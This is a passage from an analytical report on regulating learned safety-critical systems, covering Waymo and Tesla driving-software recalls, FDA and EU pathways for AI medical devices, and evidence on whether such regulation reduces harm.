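The same spring, Waymo had trouble keeping its cars within their operational design domain. On 20 April, an empty car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at roughly 40 mph. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May and meanwhile tightened its weather limits, changed its maps and installed an interim update. According to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, the company believed it could fix the software without interrupting service. Then two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and it suspended service in Dallas and five other cities.

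Floods, like fog, make a weather limit hard to apply. A forecast covers a city, but a flooded underpass may be 50 metres long, and still water can look much like wet road in a camera image. Suspending service across the city avoids this problem but prevents many trips.

### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) are Level 2 systems, so the main safeguard is the driver, with attention checks as a backup.

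NHTSA started investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021, after cars using it hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars for a software update that added warnings and stricter checks on drivers. The agency closed its investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a role. In more than half of the 109 crashes for which it had enough detail, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact.

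These failures all happened because the automation missed the obstacle and the driver, who had come to rely on it, was not watching or did not react. Attention checks were supposed to keep drivers watching, but the IIHS road study of Tesla drivers suggests that people learn to work around them, so more warnings may help less than hoped.

NHTSA evidently had doubts about the recall, because it opened a recall query on the day it closed the investigation. It knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse some of it. The query was still open in late 2025. The crashes show that the recall did not eliminate the problem. To tell whether it reduced the problem, the agency would need comparable crash rates from before and after the update.

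Two more investigations cover FSD. The first began in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall request, and it now covers about 3.2 million cars. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is examining whether the software detects when glare or dust has degraded its view and warns the driver. Because Tesla relies on cameras, glare that hides a pedestrian might also make the software less able to detect the glare.

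The second investigation, from October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove into the wrong lane. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua news agency story. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A year later, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed such incidents as under review.

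Crashes of the older kind also continue. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he was asleep with FSD on. If so, the car's perception, the attention monitor and the driver all failed at the same time. But his statement is the main evidence, and he had a motive to blame the car. The data logs could settle whether FSD was on.

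Outsiders often cannot check such claims. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further deaths in federal records that companies had partly redacted. A system can be engaged during a crash it did not cause, for instance if a drunk driver in another car was to blame.

Tesla's driverless taxis raise different questions, because nobody in them is expected to supervise. In October 2026 NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that the taxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four incidents and no crashes. The agency has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an audit of how Tesla certified a car with no steering wheel or pedals as meeting federal standards.

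### When is a software recall finished?

Car companies usually measure a recall by the share of vehicles that have received the remedy. This works well for a cracked bolt, because replacing the bolt removes the hazard, but a company can update the learned software in every car and still not fix the unsafe behaviour.

| Problem | Remedy installed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and inattentive drivers | From December 2023 | 20 crashes in updated cars by spring 2024 |
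| Waymo and school buses | 17 November 2025 | Most of the incidents that NHTSA counted |
| Waymo and floods | Interim measures, May 2026 | Two cars stopped in floodwater the same month |
| Waymo and freeway construction | 29 June 2026 | Three cars entered a closure on 5 November |

In each case the company or the regulator treated the remedy as complete, or as good enough to continue, before anyone had shown its effect on the road. Not all of the later failures mean that the remedy was useless. At least one of Waymo's later school-bus violations happened in a new way, and the company has not published the cause of the November incidents on Route 101. A recall defined by one software fault can correct that fault while the violations continue, and a child stepping off a bus is in the same danger whichever fault sends the car past it.

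The length of clean record needed to show that a fix worked depends on how often the situation arises. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed 1 in 200 stopped school buses before a fix. By the rule of three, 600 encounters without a violation would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate had fallen, and 6,000 would show that it had fallen at least tenfold. A fleet of 3,000 cars in cities with many school buses might have that many encounters within weeks, and the company's cameras could record each one. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and that number would make the calculation possible. Freeway closures are rarer and differ more from one another, so a clean record of four months may be weak evidence that a fix worked.

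It is better to install a fix at once but keep the cars out of the dangerous situation until their record shows that the fix works. Fast updates are one of the strengths of automated fleets. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, and waiting for proof first would have left the known fault on the road for longer. Waymo only partly did this on freeways, where it stopped driving in May but resumed before all its cars had the update. It did not restrict service around school buses.

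The safety engineer Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend operations if it knows its software is breaking traffic law. He points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars instead of withdrawing the cars. Waymo answered questions about the buses by citing its low overall rate of injury crashes. That rate is a reasonable argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, because human drivers would replace some of the trips and crash more often. But a low average does not show that the cars are safe next to a school bus, so it is a poor argument against avoiding a few streets for two hours a day.

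California's freeway ban requires Waymo to show that its corrections work before it may return, which reverses the usual order. After the June recall, Waymo could return when it judged the software ready. Tests with staff at the wheel can provide some of this evidence, as long as Waymo counts the closures its cars would have entered if nobody had intervened.

### How often do such failures happen?

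These cases are a poor guide to how often driving systems fail, because they came to light through a death, a video of the car or a camera on a bus. Scripps News cites a CNN analysis from June 2026 that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, including running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo alone provides more than half a million trips a week, or about 26 million a year. If there were 500 such manoeuvres in a year, that would be one in 52,000 trips, but nobody knows how many went unrecorded.

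Investigators also mainly study events in which the safeguards failed. Suppose remote assistants answer 1,000 questions about school buses and get one wrong. The investigation will describe that error in detail, and readers may conclude that remote assistance is worthless, although the other 999 answers were right. The public account would look the same if the assistants got 100 wrong and only one of those errors reached the news.

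A single case can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. It can also reveal a link between safeguards that would not appear in statistics. Uber's crash rate would not have shown that its engineers had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking because they trusted the driver.

Comparisons with human drivers need the same care, because the number of violations depends on how often drivers meet stopped buses. In January's Austin incident, five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The district has reported thousands of such violations in a school year. According to School Bus Fleet, officials told reporters that people committed the vast majority of them, as one would expect where people do most of the driving. If human drivers met a stopped bus a million times and passed it illegally 5,000 times, their rate would be 1 in 200. With 20 citations,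 Waymo would have a lower rate if its cars had met 10,000 stopped buses (1 in 500), but a higher one if they had met 1,000 (1 in 50).

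## What regulators require and how they respond

No federal agency had examined how Waymo's cars handled roadworks before the cars carried passengers on freeways. American law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles and relies on recalls to correct defects, so California could only react after the cars had driven into closures. By contrast, a company cannot sell a medical device, such as a program that reads mammograms, in the United States until the FDA has reviewed evidence for it, though that evidence is often limited.

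| Regime | Evidence before sale or service | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Usually similarity to an existing device; trials for the riskiest | FDA |
| EU medical devices | Technical file and clinical evaluation | Private bodies that governments appoint |
| US cars | Maker's certificate that the car meets federal standards | The maker; NHTSA tests some cars later |
| EU driverless cars | Safety file, audit and driving tests | National approval authorities |
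| California robotaxis | Test record and permit applications | State agencies |

### Three routes to the American medical market

Most AI devices reach the market by the 510(k) route. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. FDA staff review the maker's own test results, which for image-reading software usually come from stored scans.

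A new device can work very differently from its predicate. Muehlematter and colleagues found in 2023 that more than a third of the AI devices they studied had claimed equivalence to a device without AI. Equivalence is also a relative standard, so if nobody tested whether the predicate helped patients, a new device can match it and still not help them.

The FDA's De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. IDx-DR, the eye-screening software, used it in 2018. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it also sets conditions for later products of the same type, so one demanding decision can raise the standard for all of them. The conditions for IDx-DR's type include data on clinical performance, which means a rival that claims equivalence to IDx-DR must also test its own software on patients.

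The riskiest devices need premarket approval. The maker must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with data from a clinical trial, and the FDA normally inspects the factory. Few AI devices have gone through this process, which helps explain why so few have been tested in clinical trials.

### Software that escapes review

Some clinical software needs no regulatory review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program is not a medical device if it only advises health professionals, lets them independently review the basis for its advice, and does not analyse images or signals. The FDA kept this distinction in its final guidance of January 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

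The exemption assumes that clinicians who can check the software's reasoning will do so and will catch its mistakes. Jabbour's experiment casts doubt on this, because heat maps showing what a biased model had relied on did little to protect clinicians from its errors. The software in that experiment would count as a device because it reads images, but the same kinds of clinicians use exempt software, often in more of a hurry.

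The boundary has also been hard to apply. Epic released its first sepsis model without FDA authorisation, while a smaller company, Prenosis, took its sepsis predictor through the De Novo route in 2024. Consumer products raise similar doubts. Dexcom added generative AI wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature needed no submission, MedTech Dive reports.

The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), an opinion article, argues for widening the federal definition of a device to include AI tools that can process health-related data. It cites a 2026 test in which a language model underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of medical emergencies. This result is a good reason to regulate chatbots that people ask about symptoms. But the proposed definition also seems to cover step counters and clinics' appointment systems, so the FDA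 would still need a way to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones.

### Approving changes before they happen

A device maker normally needs to file a new submission with the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety. For machine-learning software, this could mean a submission every time the maker retrains the model. To avoid this, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the effect on benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can release any version that stays within the plan.

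The first plans date from 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress did not explicitly authorise them until the end of 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

A maker might, for example, plan to add images from a new scanner to the training data and release the retrained model only if it still finds 88 per cent of cancers in a fixed test set. Hospitals would get the improvement sooner, but no FDA reviewer would see the test results before release, so a mistake in the maker's checks, like the mismatched limits in the SMIRK project, could reach every customer.

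If a plan allows each version of the software to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before it, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed prevents this.

The FDA's wider guidance on AI devices has been in draft since January 2025. It covers what makers should submit about their data, testing and labelling, and how they should manage the software once it is in use. On 1 October 2026 the agency listed finishing the guidance among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final FDA guidance does not bind companies, though reviewers tend to expect them to follow it.

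According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, one group complained that the draft encourages monitoring after sale but does not require it, and does not clearly set out mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits. RAPS also reports that the American Medical Association urged the agency to finish the guidance because it would tell doctors more about the products they use. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, opposes universal monitoring duties. It argues that "there is no one-size-fits all approach" and that existing quality rules already provide for surveillance after sale, according to MedTech Dive. The incident data give little support to that last claim, since researchers can seldom use them to work out how often a product fails.

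### Should software sit a doctor's exams?

Generative AI strains this system because a reviewer cannot try every question a user might ask. In its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, the FDA considers grading the risk of such software along two axes. One is how independently the software acts, and the other is how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq (2026) lists four positions on the first axis:

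- It informs without directing, for example by giving a risk score for future heart disease.
- It directs the user, for example by strongly recommending emergency care.
- It acts under a professional's supervision.
- It acts alone.

A system's risk can depend more on the harm it could cause than on how autonomously it works. For example, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. The agency also doubts that adding "talk to your doctor" makes a strong recommendation any less directive.

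Evaluation before sale would resemble the training of doctors, with benchmark tests as the exam and a second stage, called clinical confirmation, as supervised practice. The second stage might involve testing the product on past cases, with actors playing patients, or in a clinic without its output affecting care. The most demanding option would be a randomised trial. The maker would have to test the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

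The analogy with doctors is useful but has weak points. In Bean's experiment, a model's exam score had almost no relationship to how well members of the public did when using it, so regulators would have to rely mostly on the supervised stage. A bad software version can also mislead patients in every hospital that runs it on the same day, whereas a bad doctor's errors affect only that doctor's patients. Software can change more suddenly than a doctor can, because the company that supplies the language model may update it without the device maker's agreement. The FDA asks how makers could detect such updates, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency for device makers to cite.

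#### Less proof now for more monitoring later

The FDA's most important question is whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product before it is sold if monitoring is stronger afterwards. This monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for declining performance.

Sampling works well for common errors. If clinicians review 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous advice, the rule of three puts the true rate below 1 in 100. To put the rate below 1 in 10,000, they would have to find none in 30,000 conversations, which would take 3,000 hours at ten an hour. Such monitoring could replace some evidence about ordinary accuracy, so long as the errors are common, but it would be a poor substitute for design safeguards against rare and serious errors.

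The FDA already allows something similar on a small scale. In its TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025, it lets selected makers of digital products for chronic conditions offer them without the usual authorisation while they collect data on how patients do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that earlier FDA guidance also allowed data gathered after sale to fill gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

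The FDA's legal power to do so is uncertain. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether existing law would be enough. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit current processes but those for monitoring may need new authority. According to Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), the whole approach would almost certainly need a change in the law. If the agency relaxed its demands before sale but could not enforce the monitoring, patients would lose some protection without the monitoring meant to make up for it.

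#### What the comments asked for

The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS published *GenAI*, an account of the competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes for thinking about risk, but not as a new classification system. The Chamber, a business federation, wants objective criteria and worked examples because two makers could otherwise describe the same product differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk.

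The Chamber sensibly asks the FDA to count needless referrals as well as missed emergencies, since a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency but would be useless. The Chamber's objection to treating products for patients as riskier by default is less convincing. There may be no professional to review such a product's answer before the patient acts on it, and the Chamber itself says that the presence of a qualified reviewer should matter.

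Groups of health care providers want developers held responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). But neither developers nor hospitals can check the whole system alone, because developers control the model and its testing while hospitals choose alert thresholds and staffing. The right threshold for Epic's second sepsis model, for example, differed widely between hospitals.

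The FDA is also considering having qualified third parties maintain test sets and run part of the evaluation, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). In earlier comments described by RAPS, AdvaMed objected to similar laboratories because they might duplicate the FDA's work and lack the context to judge a product. Independent test sets would still have a clear advantage because a maker could not tune its software to questions it had never seen.

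Covington warned in August that formal policy could be months or years away. The agency's October list now includes draft guidance on generative AI within the year. In Congress, Senator Bill Cassidy has published a draft PATIENT AI Act that would divide oversight of health AI between the FDA and the federal office for health IT and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

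In December 2026 the non-profit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to track AI devices in American hospitals. It will analyse 12 months of performance data, test some devices itself and publish the results. Hospitals are being recruited until March 2027, so the findings will not be available soon. Hospitals that volunteer may also monitor their software better than most.

### Devices in Europe and Britain

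Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, private companies called notified bodies, rather than a central agency like the FDA, check a device maker's technical file, quality system and clinical evidence. National governments appoint and supervise these bodies, but the maker chooses one and pays it. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally in Class IIa or higher, which makes this outside check compulsory. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

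The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body. Makers will have to control the quality of their data, keep automatic logs, show that the software is accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act specifically requires that overseers be made aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, though, since drivers in Victor's study hit obstacles even after being told the car might not detect them.

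The EU has postponed these duties for medical devices and other regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The device law still protects patients in the meantime, so the delay mainly affects requirements which that law does not spell out, such as those on training data. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed applying the AI Act to devices only indirectly, to spare companies two overlapping sets of rules.

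In Great Britain, makers can still put much medical software on the market as low-risk Class I devices, which they certify themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move more of it into classes that need an outside check. Stricter duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in June 2025, and that September the agency set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in health care. It also runs the AI Airlock, in which makers and regulators try ways of testing products before the rules are final.

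The MHRA also plans a shorter route for devices that trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA, have already approved. This would avoid duplicated work and speed up access. But it would also replace two reviews with one, so the MHRA would probably miss any fault the FDA had missed.

### American cars: certify first, recall later

Under a 1966 law, American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA doesn't approve a car before sale, but it buys some and tests them. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and protection in a crash. None includes a test of how well an automated driving system drives, so a car can meet all of them even if its software cannot recognise a school bus.

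Federal oversight of how well automated vehicles drive begins once they are on the road. Companies report crashes under the Standing General Order, and NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation, upgrade it to an engineering analysis and then request a recall. A company that decides its product has a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days. If a company disagrees with NHTSA, the agency must show, possibly in court, that the defect poses an unreasonable risk.

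The speed of this process varies widely. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation of Waymo in October 2025, and a recall followed within eight weeks. Its first investigation of Tesla's Autopilot took more than two years to lead to a recall. Waymo had one fleet, video of each event and a fault it could identify. Tesla's problem depended on how millions of owners behaved, so it was harder to prove and to fix.

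#### Cars without a steering wheel

Some federal standards assume a human driver, for instance by requiring mirrors or a brake pedal. A company whose car doesn't meet them can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The company must give a legal ground, for example that the car is as safe overall as one that complies, and NHTSA may attach conditions. Zoox has such an exemption.

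Tesla instead certified the Cybercab as compliant. NHTSA had adapted its occupant-protection rules to cars without manual controls in 2022, but other standards still raise questions for the agency's audit. If the certification stands, Tesla can build as many Cybercabs as it likes. Either way, the dispute is mostly about equipment, such as mirrors, and a car that meets the equipment standards could still drive through a red light.

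#### State permits

US states decide whether self-driving vehicles may use their roads, and their rules differ greatly. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public use, and a different agency licenses passenger services. In Texas, a company can get authorisation largely by declaring that its vehicles meet the state's requirements.

California's April 2026 rules let its Department of Motor Vehicles impose targeted restrictions, such as limits on a fleet's size, area, speed or operation in bad weather. A regulator that can only suspend a whole service may hesitate to act on a limited fault, because a suspension also stops trips that the cars would drive safely. The freeway ban was a targeted response, and Waymo kept carrying passengers on surface streets. According to CBS News, the department wants evidence that the cars can handle emergency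 vehicles as well as construction zones before it lifts the ban.

The pending version of the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in early 2026, would require a safety case for automated driving systems and raise the cap on exempted cars from 2,500 to 90,000 a year for each maker. It would also limit states' power to regulate how the vehicles perform. A safety case would add evidence that federal law does not now require, but only if someone independent reviews it. Without that review, the bill would weaken state safeguards and replace them with an unchecked document.

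### Approval before driving in other countries

The European Union requires vehicles to be approved before sale. Under rules from 2022, a maker of fully automated vehicles has to submit a safety file, undergo an audit of how it manages safety, and pass tests on tracks and roads. The rules initially limited approval to 1,500 vehicles per type a year. The AI Act applies to vehicles only indirectly, by requiring the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

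The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules has worked on a wider regulation for automated driving systems. Its expert group endorsed a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the full forum for a vote that June. The draft combines a safety case, an audit, tests and reporting once the cars are in use. Countries that require prior approval could recognise each other's certificates. A parallel text serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so different parties could check the same technical requirements in different countries.

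Safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. A company will have to take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. Withholding safety information from the authorities or giving them false information can be a crime, and Cruise's silence about the dragging in San Francisco shows why such an offence is useful. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and in 2025 it brought forward permits for pilot passenger services to spring 2026.

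China requires both national approval of vehicles and local permission to operate them. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars for specified roads, one at up to 50 km/h and the other at up to 80 km/h. Robotaxi companies need permits from the cities where they operate. The ministry has also tightened its rules on driver assistance since a crash in March 2025 killed three people in a Xiaomi car. It told carmakers not to test unfinished software on customers or advertise assistance as self-driving, and it later published draft compulsory safety tests for Level 2 systems, which would apply from 2027.

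### The Benavides verdict

Courts can impose costs that regulators have not. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had bent down to look for his phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensation at $129 million, held Tesla responsible for a third of it, and added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla's share came to about $243 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict in 2026, and Tesla has appealed.

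The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and supervised drivers better. The jury accepted that a distracted driver and a badly designed safeguard could share the blame. Lawsuits can also uncover evidence, and in this one an expert for the plaintiffs recovered the car's crash data, which Tesla had said it could not find. But lawsuits are a slow way to correct faults. This verdict came more than six years after the crash and concerned an old version of the software.

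A medical device's route to market affects its maker's liability. Since a 2008 Supreme Court decision, patients can seldom sue under state law over the design of a device that has premarket approval, because the FDA has already judged that design. Makers of devices cleared through the 510(k) route mostly lack this protection. At least in principle, then, a maker that submits less evidence before marketing a device is more exposed to lawsuits over it. Patients still have to prove that the software caused their injury, and the TruDi cases show how hard that can be.

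### Release early or demand proof?

Delaying a product also harms people if it is safer than what they use now. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND compared several hundred possible futures for self-driving cars. Letting the cars on the road when they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver nearly always saved more lives than waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer, partly because the cars improved with use.

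Their scenarios assume that regulators know the cars are 10 per cent safer, which is hard to establish. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a company would need to drive about 200 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement that small, so someone has to decide whether to allow most of those miles before knowing whether the cars are safer.

In a made-up example, human drivers in a city would have 400 injury crashes over a year. A new driverless fleet could take over all of their driving, with an 80 per cent chance of halving the crash rate and a 20 per cent chance of doubling it. After three months, the city can tell which is true and withdraw a bad fleet.

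| Policy | Crashes if the fleet is good | Crashes if it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Full release, no monitoring | 200 | 800 | 320 |
| Full release, withdrawn after three months if bad | 200 | 500 | 260 |
| A tenth of the miles for three months, then all or none | 245 | 410 | 278 |

On average, waiting is the worst policy and full release with monitoring is the best, but gradual release comes close and limits the damage if the fleet is bad. Gradual release is also realistic, since even with a tenth of the miles, a good fleet would have about 5 crashes in three months and a bad one about 20, a difference that is easy to detect. The advantage disappears if nobody counts the crashes or if the operator can delay withdrawal.

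This makes early release easier to defend for driving than for medicine, provided that the company publishes how many miles its cars have driven. A crash usually damages a car and is reported within days, whereas a missed cancer may not be discovered for two years, and hospitals rarely report how often they used the software. The case for running a trial first is therefore stronger for software that decides who gets treated, particularly where patients already receive good care that the software could make worse. Where patients have little access to care, as with eye screening in many clinics, waiting does more harm and a cautious early release is easier to justify.

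### Evidence that regulation reduces harm

The best comparison for medical devices predates most of today's AI products. In a 2016 *BMJ* paper, Hwang and colleagues studied 309 novel heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices. At the time, the EU demanded much less evidence for such devices than the United States did. Of the devices approved first in Europe, 27 per cent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 per cent of those approved first in the United States. After adjustment, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

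This suggests that requiring more proof keeps some dangerous products off the market. But the study was not a controlled experiment, because companies chose where to apply first and may have taken their less certain products to Europe. European patients also got the good devices sooner, and the study did not weigh that benefit against the harm.

NHTSA's Charles Kahane estimated in 2015 that car safety technologies linked to federal standards had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The total overstates the effect of regulation because it includes lives saved by equipment that makers fitted before the law required it. It still shows that measurable requirements can work when a regulator knows what to require, but there is not yet an equivalent of the seat-belt rule for software that has to recognise a closed lane.

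Evidence on the newer rules for learned systems is weaker. California removed a known hazard from its roads when it suspended Cruise in 2023, but researchers cannot tell from the crash data how many injuries this prevented. Comparing strict and lenient states would not help much, because Waymo uses largely the same software in California and Texas. Regulators could produce better evidence by phasing in new duties. If the FDA made local monitoring compulsory in a randomly chosen half of hospitals for the first year, researchers could compare missed diagnoses and harmful errors between the two groups. They would have to look for errors the same way in both groups, because hospitals that monitor their software will find more of them.
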